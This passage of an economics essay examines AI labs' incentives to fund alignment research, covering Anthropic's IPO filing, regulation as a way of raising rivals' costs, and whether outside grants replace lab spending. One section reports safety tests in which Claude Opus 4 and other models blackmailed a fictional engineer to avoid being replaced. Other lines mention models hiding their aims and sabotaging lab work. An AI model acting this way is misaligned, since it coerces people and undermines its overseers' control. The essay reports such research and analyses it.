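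The people a safety team attracts to a lab don't necessarily work on alignment. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. A safety team that attracts such people helps its lab build more capable AI sooner, and the lab may value the team partly for that reason.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's application to sell shares, filed on October 26, 2026, is the most detailed statement so far of how safety affects a lab's business. On its cover, Anthropic presented its unusual structure as consistent with its commitment to safety. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect and remove a majority of the directors, and the founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. In principle, this structure protects spending that ordinary shareholders might want to cut. Mowshowitz called the trust a good governance body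 but not a safety body, and noted that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

Investors have some reason to value a lab's reputation for safety. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes safety as central to Anthropic's brand, but advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could delay products or limit what the company earns from its most capable models. In June, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* had presented the IPO as a test of whether safety raises or lowers a company's value. It is a poor test because Anthropic's growth could explain its valuation without any premium for safety. Private investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, more than OpenAI's $852 billion, but its revenue was also running at $47 billion a year, up from $10 billion a year earlier.

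The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Some of the warnings present safety as a disadvantage for the company. Anthropic told investors that its position on AI safety could bring political backlash or disproportionate regulation, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

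In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported the company's warning that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation and lead customers to delay or give up purchases. The dispute arose from limits on how customers may use the models. A lab could do a great deal of alignment research without imposing such limits, so the dispute is weak evidence about whether the research itself is bad for business.

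Other warnings in the filing are reasons to fund alignment research. Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could sabotage that work or introduce faults into later models. Anthropic would bear most of the early damage, so it has a strong private reason to find out whether it can trust its own agents. The company also warned that its ability to measure alignment may decline because models are getting better at hiding their aims.

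A lab has a weaker private motive to prevent larger accidents, because most of the harm would fall on outsiders. Anthropic acknowledged that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing contains little about the risks to anyone but investors, and proposed a second prospectus for the public. Securities law requires companies to disclose only what could cost investors money, so investors who read such filings learn to price only those risks.

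Anthropic's filing was still candid to some extent. State of AI had predicted that the company would describe catastrophic risk in terms of liability and reputation. The filing does mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz found that it mentioned such risks only briefly and treated alignment problems mostly as ordinary business matters. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported in November that, despite its openness about danger, Anthropic was losing allies in the safety movement that had helped to create it.

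### The blackmail headlines

Publishing bad news about its own model is a credible sign that a lab takes care, because doing so can hurt the lab, but readers may take the news as evidence of a bad model. In May 2025 Anthropic described a test of Claude Opus 4 in which the model worked as an assistant at an invented company. It read emails revealing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair in 84 percent of runs, even when the replacement supposedly shared its values.

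TechCrunch's headline said that Anthropic's new model turned to blackmail when engineers tried to take it offline, and the BBC's was similar. Neither mentioned that the engineers were fictional. The articles explained the set-up, but many more people see a headline than read the article.

A month later, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which put 16 models from several developers through similar tests. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. The researchers had seen no such behaviour in real use. The comparison showed that other developers' models shared Claude's fault, which made the fault less embarrassing for Anthropic.

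The coverage did no obvious commercial damage. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August, though it might have grown faster without the headlines. Business customers evidently cared more about how well Claude wrote code than about how it behaved in a fictional scandal, so they also had little reason to reward the company for studying that behavior.

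Economic theory suggests that buyers should think worse of a lab that withholds its results than of one that publishes bad ones. Suppose three labs have run the same test, their models misbehaved in 10, 50 and 90 percent of runs, and buyers know that all three have results. Once the best lab publishes, buyers assume an average of 70 percent for the other two. The lab with 50 percent therefore does better by publishing too, and only the worst lab stays silent.

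This reasoning fails when buyers don't know which labs have run the test, because a lab that reports nothing may have terrible results or none at all. A lab can then avoid bad publicity by not running the test, so the risk of bad publicity discourages the research itself as well as its publication. Requiring every lab to run the same tests and report the results would remove the advantage of not testing. It would also make honest labs look less unusual, as Anthropic did for itself by testing its rivals' models.

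### Which research pays for itself

The private payoffs favour work whose results somebody can see or whose absence hurts the lab directly.

| Kind of research | Main private payoff | Private incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing errors and cheating in ordinary use | Customers notice and switch suppliers | Strong |
| Monitoring a lab's own AI agents | Fewer faults and less sabotage inside the lab | Strong while the damage stays inside |
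| Demonstrating dangerous behaviour in tests | Attracts researchers, but risks bad headlines | Mixed |
| Detecting well-hidden deception | Protects the lab's own work; customers can't judge it | Moderate at best |
| Designing systems that are safe from the start | Distant and uncertain | Weak |
| Preventing harm from interactions between different companies' agents | No single lab can claim much of the credit | Weak |

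The last two rows are among the areas in which labs have published little. This may be because labs gain little from that research, though they may also have neglected it because it is difficult.

The boundary between the rows will move as AI changes. Labs had little commercial reason to study deceptive agents when their models only answered questions. Now that agents write most of a lab's code, a deceptive agent could ruin months of work, so some of what used to be research for the common good now protects the lab itself. But a lab may still stop this research once its agents are safe enough for its own purposes.

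Customers can also reward a lab for hiding a model's faults. They see only how the model behaves in front of them, so a lab earns as much from training that hides a bad tendency as from training that removes it. If hiding it is cheaper, competition for customers will favour the lab that hides it, and the fault will be harder to find before it causes harm.

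## When does a lab gain if rivals adopt its safety methods?

A lab usually loses customers when a rival adopts a safety method that also improves the product. In the earlier example, each rival that adopted the method cost the inventor $30 million in profit and saved it only $10 million in expected losses from a disaster. But the inventor can gain if rivals must adopt the method. It has already paid to develop the method and build it into its products, while its rivals still have to adapt theirs, which may force them to raise prices or leave the market.

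### Raising rivals' costs

Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares it with the better-known strategy of selling below cost until competitors go bankrupt. A firm that raises its rivals' costs doesn't have to lose money first, and it gains even if the rivals stay in business. The paper's example is a mandatory product standard, which may shut out competitors at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

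Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones. Suppose that a standard adds *m* to what it costs the small firms to serve one more customer, and *c* to the dominant firm's average cost. If the dominant firm keeps its output the same, the strategy pays when the price rises by more than *c*, which means

*m* × *r*/(*r* + *k*) > *c*

where *r* is how much the small firms' output responds to a one-dollar change in price, and *k* is how much customers' demand responds.

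Suppose a rule adds $10 per customer to small labs' costs and $3 to the leader's. If *r* is three times *k*, the price rises by $7.50 and the leader gains $4.50 per customer. If *k* is three times *r*, the price rises by only $2.50 and the leader loses 50 cents per customer. The strategy therefore works best when customers have no alternatives, and free models not covered by the rule would make it less effective.

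Many safety costs hardly depend on the number of customers. A lab needs people to test its models and report incidents whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. A fixed compliance cost of $50 million a year is 0.25 percent of revenue for a lab earning $20 billion, but 25 percent for one earning $200 million. If the smaller lab would have made $20 million a year in profit without this cost, it loses $30 million a year with it.

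The theory originally focused on costs that rise with output. *Raising rivals fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, examines the range of fixed costs for which the strategy is profitable. A fixed cost doesn't directly change the price a surviving rival wants to charge, so the leader gains mainly if some rival leaves or never enters. A rule that costs each lab a fixed $50 million might therefore protect OpenAI from a start-up, but it wouldn't protect OpenAI from Google.

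### Publishing the rule but not the know-how

A lab that wants its method to become the standard has to publish something about it, because a regulator can hardly require a method that nobody else knows. But the more the lab publishes, the more cheaply its rivals can comply.

*The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) models this problem for pollution rules. A regulator announces a standard, firms do research to make compliance cheaper, and the regulator then revises the standard based on the results. Good research can lead to a stricter rule, which raises the innovator's own costs along with everyone else's. In a numerical example, a monopolist therefore does no research. With two identical firms, neither can safely hold back on research, because the other could innovate and get the rule tightened at its expense. Regulation then achieves 99 percent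 of the possible gain to society, compared with 83 percent under monopoly.

That is a case in which competition increases research for the common good, but the effect fades when firms can copy each other:

| Share of each firm's technology that the other can use | Research by each firm | Pollution the final rule removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.08 | 97% |
| 20% | 0.06 | 96% |
| 40% | 0.04 | 95% |
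| 60% | 0.02 | 93% |
| 80% or more | 0 | 90% |

These numbers depend on the assumed costs and demand, as Puller warned. The rule in this example achieves about nine tenths of the possible gain even without research, because firms can already comply at a cost. In alignment, a regulator can't count on firms being able to comply, because nobody yet knows how to meet some of the requirements it might want to set.

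A lab that wants an advantage over its rivals would do best to publish enough about a safety method for a regulator to require it, while keeping private the know-how that makes compliance cheap. An ordinary research paper that omits the code and the failed attempts has much the same effect, even if the lab doesn't intend it.

### Seat belts, gasoline and refrigerants

Volvo began fitting Nils Bohlin's three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use the patent for free. The company has long presented this as putting lives before profit, but how much profit it gave up is debatable. Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven had patented another three-point belt in 1955, carmakers could fit simpler lap belts, and many buyers didn't want belts at all.

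Volvo also benefited by becoming the best-known name in car safety, and it had years of experience with the belts by 1968, when American rules began to require shoulder belts in the front of most new cars. The free patent made the belt much easier for governments to require, though none of this proves that Volvo expected to profit from such rules.

According to Puller, the oil company Unocal applied for a patent on cleaner gasoline in December 1990 and showed its research to California's air regulator six months later without mentioning the application. The regulator adopted a standard that overlapped with the patent. In 1995, a year and a half before the standard took effect, Unocal announced that it would collect royalties, and courts let it charge infringing refiners 5.75 cents a gallon. An AI lab would find this hard to repeat because patents protect alignment methods poorly.

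DuPont's motives are harder to judge. The chemical company was the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were widely used in refrigerators and damage the ozone layer. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont's economic interests helped shape the agreement. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international limits offered DuPont and a few other producers a better market for substitutes. Puller notes that some analysts thought DuPont planned an early phase-out to speed up regulation and hurt rivals that had no substitutes.

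DuPont's timing doesn't suggest a carefully prepared plan. *DuPont position statement on the chlorofluorocarbon/ozone/greenhouse issues* (1986) reported that by 1980 the company had identified alternatives for some uses of CFCs but not all. Greenpeace's case study *Du Pont* reports that on March 4, 1988, after the Protocol was signed, DuPont's chairman still told US senators that the science did not point to a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". DuPont announced its phase-out later that month, and INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026) describes the announcement as the end of nearly two decades of wavering.

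Between the letter and the announcement, an international panel of scientists reported new evidence of ozone loss. The evidence may have changed DuPont's mind, or the company may have concluded that strict limits were coming and that it should be ready to sell the replacements. Maxwell and Briscoe also give weight to the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of US regulation, so their account is consistent with both explanations.

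### From company policies to legal duties

AI labs' published safety frameworks became law within about two years. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own.

In July 2025 the European Union published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code gives developers of the most capable models one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires them to assess and reduce severe risks whether or not they sign. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, put it into practice and keep regulators informed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

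California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires a company to publish a framework and follow it if the company has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. The company must also report critical safety incidents to the state. It can change its framework if it publishes the new version and gives its reasons.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company had helped to pass SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. SB 53 is a poor example of raising rivals' costs. It cost Anthropic relatively little because the company already had a safety framework, but so did its main competitors. A lab with $200 million in revenue doesn't have to publish a framework at all. The law also doesn't make anyone adopt Anthropic's methods, since each company writes its own framework.

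Amodei now wants rules that would cost more to follow. Models above a threshold of computing power would have to pass outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Labs that had already learned how to pass these tests would have an advantage.

### The rulebook, the standards body and the accord

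In August 2026 the White House presented a voluntary system for testing frontier models to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading companies. Developers could give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, including its thresholds and the list of "trusted partners" who would get early access to the most powerful models.

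Smaller labs and open-source developers worried that the system would entrench closed models with government approval. It reportedly left out open-weight models, which anyone can download. That could help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles, but it could also hurt them if customers came to prefer models that the government had reviewed. The secrecy gives the companies that attended an advantage, because nobody else can prepare for tests they haven't seen.

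The labs were also working on their own standards body. In July, Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed an organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, compared the effort to safety cooperation between airlines.

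The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). They now hoped to launch the body without federal oversight by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors, but its enforcement powers were still unclear.

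Whether the body can raise anyone's costs will depend largely on those powers. Federal law requires most American brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which a government agency oversees. A private AI authority could bind only its members, but it would put pressure on other developers if insurers, government agencies or large customers began to ask for its certificate.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, puts still less pressure on smaller firms. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). President Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start". Companies that didn't sign have no duties under it. But the accord mentions possible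 future laws or regulations, and if officials based them on the accord, the signatories would probably have more say than other firms.

### Entrenchment or a level playing field

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but questioned who should set them, which companies should have a say and who would benefit. Cohere competes with these labs for business customers, so Gomez has an interest in the outcome too.

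The labs can reply that common rules let them spend on safety without falling behind their rivals. Anthropic made part of this argument in February, when it dropped its promise to pause because it did not want to be the only lab bound by one.

Suppose an extra month of testing costs a lab $100 million, plus $400 million in business lost to rivals that launch sooner, and the lab values the added safety at $300 million. It won't do the testing if its rivals don't. If a rule makes every lab wait the extra month, the cost falls to $100 million and the lab welcomes the rule. But the same rule could ruin a company with $200 million in revenue, so Gomez's complaint can be right even if the labs' reply is sincere.

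Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, give a reason to expect common rules to protect established labs even if nobody intends it. They analyze a market in which an established company and a newcomer each train a simple statistical model, dividing its training data between performance and safety. Customers choose the model that performs better. The established company must meet a stricter safety requirement because regulators and the public watch it more closely.

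A safety requirement limits an established company's performance, so a newcomer without that requirement can match it even if the established company has unlimited data. With settings based on real language models, the newcomer at first needs as much data as the established company. Beyond a certain dataset size, if the established company collects ten times as much data, the newcomer needs only about 5.6 times as much to keep up, and eventually it needs no additional data.

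Entering the market gets harder for a newcomer as its safety requirement and the established company's converge. The established company loses some performance relative to the newcomer because its requirement is stricter. Halving that loss multiplies the amount of data the newcomer needs by roughly 8 when the loss is large and by about 15 when it is smaller. If both companies face the same requirement, the newcomer loses this advantage completely.

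But the newcomer owes its advantage to being less safe, and Jagadeesan and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom. Exempting small firms therefore preserves competition but reduces safety somewhat. The model probably exaggerates the conflict between competition and safety when it comes to everyday reliability, because many customers will pay for that. It also covers only whether a newcomer can enter the market, not whether it survives.

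### How to tell the motives apart

A lab might support an expensive safety rule because it wants safer AI or because it wants to exclude competitors, so its choices when those motives conflict would be better evidence. A lab that mainly wants safer AI should want compliance to be cheap. It would give away code, tests and records of failed attempts, and help smaller developers use them. A lab that wants to exclude competitors would publish the requirement but keep those materials to itself. Anthropic's release of its testing tool Petri supports the view that it mainly wants safer AI, though the tool reveals little about how Anthropic trains its models.

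A lab trying to exclude small competitors would oppose exemptions for developers whose models are too weak to do much harm. Anthropic supported SB 53, which has a revenue threshold, and its own proposal covers only models above a threshold of computing power. This is evidence against an intent to exclude start-ups, but a threshold can still subject a competitor to the rules just as it becomes a serious threat.

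A lab's support for a rule would also be informative if the lab could not yet meet the rule, or if it kept supporting the rule after rivals had found a cheaper way to comply. Internal documents might settle why a lab supports a rule. In the Unocal case, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that company officials had discussed how to get California to require what their patents covered. No comparable documents from AI labs have become public. The new standards body will provide some evidence when it decides who can vote on its rules and what a small company must pay for certification.

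### Good rules for selfish reasons

The public can benefit from a standard that a company supports for selfish reasons. Salop and Scheffman concluded that higher costs usually hurt consumers by raising prices, but they considered only buyers and sellers, and much of the harm from a dangerous AI system would fall on other people. A rule that cost AI users $2 billion in higher prices but cut the public's expected losses by $5 billion would be worth having, even if the lab that backed it only wanted to hurt a rival.

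In Puller's model, when one firm's compliance costs are much higher than the other's, the more efficient firm does extra research to bring about a strict rule and drive its rival out. Consumers still gain and pollution falls. The regulator relaxes the rule to preserve competition if the cost gap is small, and abandons it if the gap is extreme.

In AI, driving out a careless lab would also remove one possible source of disaster. But a fixed compliance cost is equally hard on careful labs, and the industry could lose a promising line of research if one of them were driven out.

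A self-interested standard is most likely to go wrong by favouring what the leader already sells. In its 1986 statement, DuPont recommended wider use of CFC-22, a refrigerant that it said was already in large-scale production. CFC-22 damages the ozone layer much less than the chemicals it replaced, but it still does some damage, and governments later had to phase it out too. Many of the next substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to cut. A leading AI lab could similarly get its own tests written into law, and then have a commercial reason to defend them even after researchers had shown that a deceptive model could pass.

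## Does outside funding add to lab spending or replace it?

A researcher whose salary comes from a lab has less reason to show that the lab's favourite test is flawed. Governments and philanthropists can pay independent researchers instead. But labs can use that research too, and may respond by spending less on their own, which economists call crowding out.

### How a grant can disappear

In the voluntary contribution model, where labs split their budgets between private use and shared research, five labs with budgets of 100 and *a* = 0.1 each spend 2.17 on alignment research, or 10.87 in total. Suppose a foundation now pays a university to do another 5. Each lab's best choice *g* then satisfies

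(1 − *a*)(5*g* + 5) = *a*(100 − *g*)

and falls to 1.20. The labs' own research drops to 5.98, so the new total is 10.98. The grant of 5 has added only 0.11.

The labs spend the other 4.89 on private purposes, such as making their products more capable. If the foundation had instead given each lab 1 in cash, total research would have been the same.

The fraction of a grant that survives is

*a*/(*N*(1 − *a*) + *a*)

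where *N* is the number of labs. With *a* = 0.1, that is 10 percent for a single lab, 2.2 percent for five labs and 1.1 percent for ten. More labs therefore make crowding out worse as well as free-riding.

If a government raises the 5 by taxing each lab 1, the total does not change. Each lab cuts its voluntary research by 1, which leaves it with the same amount for private use. Peter Warr proved in 1983 that moving money between contributors leaves the total unchanged, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian generalised the result in 1986. Faias and colleagues explain that the same logic applies to tax-funded research.

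Earmarking the money may not help either. Suppose a government taxes a lab that works only on detecting deception and spends the money on interpretability. The taxed lab then spends that much less on detecting deception. If a second lab works on both subjects, it can move the same amount from interpretability to detecting deception, and total spending on each subject returns to its original level.

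### When a grant does add research

If labs already spend nothing on a subject, a grant adds research from the first dollar, because the labs have no spending to cut. In the example, the five labs stop spending once the foundation's grant reaches 11.1, and every dollar beyond that adds a full dollar to the total. A grant of 20 would therefore raise the total from 10.87 to 20. The lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) make the same point about tax-funded research, which has an effect only once it has driven private contributions to zero.

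Funding alignment research by taxing labs that do none also raises the total slightly. In the earlier example, one lab cared more than the rest and did all the research, for a total of 20. If a government takes 1 from each of the other four labs and spends it on research, the first lab cuts back by 3.2 and the total rises to 20.8.

Crowding out is also weaker if contributors value giving for its own sake. *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990) calls this motive "warm glow". Someone who gives to a charity partly to feel generous, or to avoid guilt, doesn't get the same satisfaction when the government gives instead. A lab has similar reasons to do its own research, since an outside grant to a university doesn't improve the lab's reputation or attract researchers to it.

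To see how much this matters, suppose each lab chooses *g* to maximise

0.9·ln(100 − *g*) + 0.05·ln(*G*) + 0.05·ln(*g*)

where *G* is all research and the last term is what the lab gets from doing its own. The five labs then spend 31.25 in total. A grant of 5 leads them to cut only 0.7, so it adds 4.3. But not every private benefit protects a grant in this way. If each dollar of research simply returned 50 cents in profit, the labs would do twice as much research as in the original example, but the grant would still add only 0.11.

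The effect also depends on the form of the grant. In the original example, a foundation that added 46 cents to every dollar the labs spent on alignment research would also pay 5, but the labs would keep spending 10.87, for a total of 15.87. The extra research still gives the labs a reason to spend less, but the match makes their own research cheaper, and with these preferences the two effects cancel. In practice, labs might relabel product work as alignment research to claim the match.

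A match gives a lab no more reason to spend if the government funds it by cutting its own research. If the government refunds 30 cents of every dollar a lab spends and does 30 cents less research itself, the lab's extra dollar costs it 70 cents and adds only 70 cents' worth of research in total. The lab still pays a dollar for each dollar of added research, as it did without the match.

Finally, grants can help a lab get more from each dollar it spends on research by training alignment researchers it can hire or funding testing tools it can download. Anthropic, for example, used the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect software to build Petri. Anthropic might have built something similar anyway, but public money made its safety project cheaper without replacing the lab's own work.

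### Evidence from charity, medicine and defence

In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni (1993) tested the theory on 108 economics students. They played in groups of three, and each player had seven tokens to keep or contribute. Given the payoffs, each player would contribute three tokens in equilibrium. Some groups had to contribute two tokens per player as a tax, so in theory each player should have added only one more, for the same total of three.

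Counting the tax, the taxed players contributed an average of 0.57 tokens more than the others, so crowding out offset 71.5 percent of the tax. In the last round before players changed groups, the figure was 84 percent. Players couldn't contribute less than the tax, which may have made crowding out look smaller than it was. Field studies that Andreoni cites found much less crowding out, with government grants reducing private donations by 5 to 28 percent of the grants' value.

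Companies' research budgets are a closer comparison than gifts to charity. David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed 33 sets of results from the previous 35 years:

| Level of the study | Results | Results in which public money replaced private money overall |
|---|---|---|
| Firm or smaller unit | 19 | 9 |
| Industry or country | 14 | 2 |
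| Total | 33 | 11 |

The reviewers declined to draw a general conclusion from such varied studies, but they gave two reasons why the industry and country studies may be too optimistic. A promising new technology attracts both public and private money, so the two can rise together even if neither causes the other. Public spending also raises scientists' pay. If a company has to pay the same researchers 10 percent more, its research budget rises by 10 percent but it does no more research.

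The second problem applies strongly to alignment because the field has few experienced researchers. A nonprofit that uses a grant to hire someone from a lab adds much less research than the grant pays for, even if the lab keeps the same budget and looks for a replacement.

David and colleagues also suspected that agencies make crowding out worse by choosing projects likely to succeed, which companies would often have paid for anyway. Public basic research seems less likely to replace company spending. One study they reviewed, on the American drug industry, found that a 10 percent increase in the stock of public basic research raised companies' own research by about 5 percent after six to eight years.

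More recent studies are better at separating cause from effect. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) relies on how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards grants. Committees score the applications, and each institute funds the best-scoring ones until its money runs out. Luck largely determines which applications near the cutoff get funded, so some research areas receive more money than others for reasons unrelated to how promising they are.

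An extra $10 million in NIH grants for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, net of any private work the grants displaced. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to five. About half of the patents that built on NIH research were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. Patent counts also don't measure spending. Azoulay and colleagues point out that better public research could help companies patent more while investing less.

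Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, measured spending directly, using data on industries in many rich countries and on individual French firms. Defence budgets often change for political or military reasons that have little to do with an industry's prospects, so they used those changes to isolate the effect of public money. A 10 percent increase in government-funded research led to roughly 5 or 6 percent more privately funded research.

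These results count against the model's prediction that public money almost entirely replaces private money. They are less reassuring about alignment research that only helps prevent catastrophes. A drug company can sell a drug based on public research, and a defence contractor can hope for an order from the army that paid for the early work, but a lab that builds on a university's work on catastrophic risk usually has nothing extra to sell. The evidence is therefore most relevant to research that also makes AI products more reliable.

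### Who funds alignment research outside the labs

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for independent researchers, in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects. Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) has long been the largest philanthropic funder in the field. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could become much larger than either.

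| Funder | Announced sum | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million by February 2026 | The British government and partners, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million |
| Coefficient Giving | $40 million in a 2025 call for technical safety proposals, one of several programmes | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic |
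| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion for all its causes in the year from March 2026 | Its shares in OpenAI |
| Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA | £59 million over several years | The British government |

The sums cover different periods and purposes, so adding them up would be misleading. The OpenAI Foundation's billion also has to pay for medical research, help for workers and community projects. AI safety is part of a category called "AI resilience", which also includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on children. In October 2025 the foundation had promised $25 billion for health and AI resilience together, with no deadline.

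Much of this outside money comes from the labs or from people who own shares in them. In the model, OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project is a perfect substitute for research inside OpenAI. If the company cut its own alignment budget by £5.6 million to pay for the gift, total research would be no higher. The gift could still help, because independent researchers can publish results that a lab might have kept to itself.

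The OpenAI Foundation has a more serious conflict of interest. It held about 26 percent of the company in October 2025. If it paid $100 million for research that OpenAI would otherwise have done, the company would save $100 million, and about $74 million of that would benefit other shareholders. To avoid this, the foundation would have to choose research that the company wasn't going to fund.

Outside funding is easiest to redirect when it goes directly to a lab. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, partly to gain influence over its approach to safety. A grant like that can free the lab's other money for other uses.

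Anthropic's planned share sale could greatly increase outside funding, because its co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, though not necessarily to AI safety. Donors whose fortunes depend on a lab's share price may be less willing to fund research that could embarrass the lab. Their giving would also shrink in a downturn, when labs would have the most reason to cut their own safety budgets.

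Most grants, including the Alignment Project's, are probably too small to crowd out lab spending as the model predicts. Managers at a company as rich as Anthropic are unlikely to change their plans because a university has won a £1 million grant, and may not hear about it. They would find it much harder to ignore a foundation that spent $1 billion a year on alignment alone.

### How support for alignment can misfire

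A grant can do harm even when it adds research. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) advised governments and foundations to favour work that reduces large-scale risks a lot relative to how much it improves products. They suggested, for example, research on AI systems that avoid seeking power, on detecting unusual behaviour, and on model organisms (deliberately flawed models). Labs already have reasons to improve their products, so grants for that may just replace company spending.

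Guest and colleagues described four ways in which support for alignment could increase risk. In a rough ranking, they put the danger of speeding up capabilities first. A method that makes a model more useful brings in revenue that the lab can spend on training a stronger one. Researchers who want to build more capable AI may also describe their work as safety research to get a grant, which is easiest when a large programme defines safety loosely. Guest and colleagues suggested sometimes sharing results only with people who work on safeguards. That would turn a public good into a club good, and they acknowledged that it would make the results harder to check and build on.

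Alignment work can also create a false sense of security. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened and insulted users. Microsoft could probably have prevented much of this with existing training methods, but those methods might not have worked on more capable systems. Guest and colleagues thought the failure may have been good for the world, because it made more people aware of the problem while doing little harm.

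Another danger, called the "dangerous valley", is that partial progress can make a model safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for society. Suppose a release would earn a lab $1 billion and be worth $5 billion to society as a whole, but the model might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion, and the lab would bear 1 percent of that cost.

| Chance of disaster | Lab's expected gain from release | Society's expected gain from release | Does the lab release? |
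|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$1 billion | −$195 billion | No |
| 5% | $0.5 billion | −$45 billion | Yes |
| 0.3% | $0.97 billion | $2 billion | Yes |

In this example, a grant that lowers the chance of disaster from 20 to 5 percent makes society worse off, because the lab now releases a model it would have held back. A further grant that lowers the chance to 0.3 percent makes the release worthwhile for everyone. When the chance is between 0.5 and 10 percent, the lab releases the model even though society would be better off if it didn't. A regulator that could block a release would remove the problem, so funding for alignment research works better when a regulator has that power.

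The last danger is that alignment makes an AI system more useful to a developer with bad intentions, such as a totalitarian government that wants to watch its citizens. Guest and colleagues recommended keeping powerful chips and model weights away from such developers. They still considered alignment work extremely valuable and expected that funders could manage all four dangers.

Funding neglected work makes outside money less likely to replace lab spending, but labs may not use results that do little for their products. A funder can partly solve this by also paying for the engineering that makes a method easy to adopt, such as working code and tests on several models. That engineering is less likely to attract academics than the original discovery, because it produces few papers.

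### What data would show crowding out

No published data show a lab cutting its alignment research because outside funding increased. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team more than a year before the Alignment Project began, and according to the best-documented account, the cause was competition for chips inside the company. There is also no evidence that outside funding led labs to spend more. Labs' safety work and outside funding may both have grown because AI became more capable and more worrying.

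Researchers could separate these explanations with Azoulay and colleagues' method if labs published comparable budgets for each kind of alignment research and the Alignment Project kept its reviewers' scores. They could use the scores to find subjects that won more borderline grants than others by luck. If outside funding crowds out lab spending, labs would reduce their own work on those subjects. Sixty projects are probably too few for a clear answer, though.

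Researchers should also measure how much research each lab can use, because that amount can rise even when spending falls. Suppose five labs each spend 10 on alignment research and keep all of it secret. If a foundation pays for 5 of public research, each lab in the model cuts its own spending by 4.5. The industry spends 22.5 less, but each lab now has 10.5 worth of research to use instead of 10. University researchers and new labs, which had none before, now have 5.

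## Can labs pay for shared safety research together?

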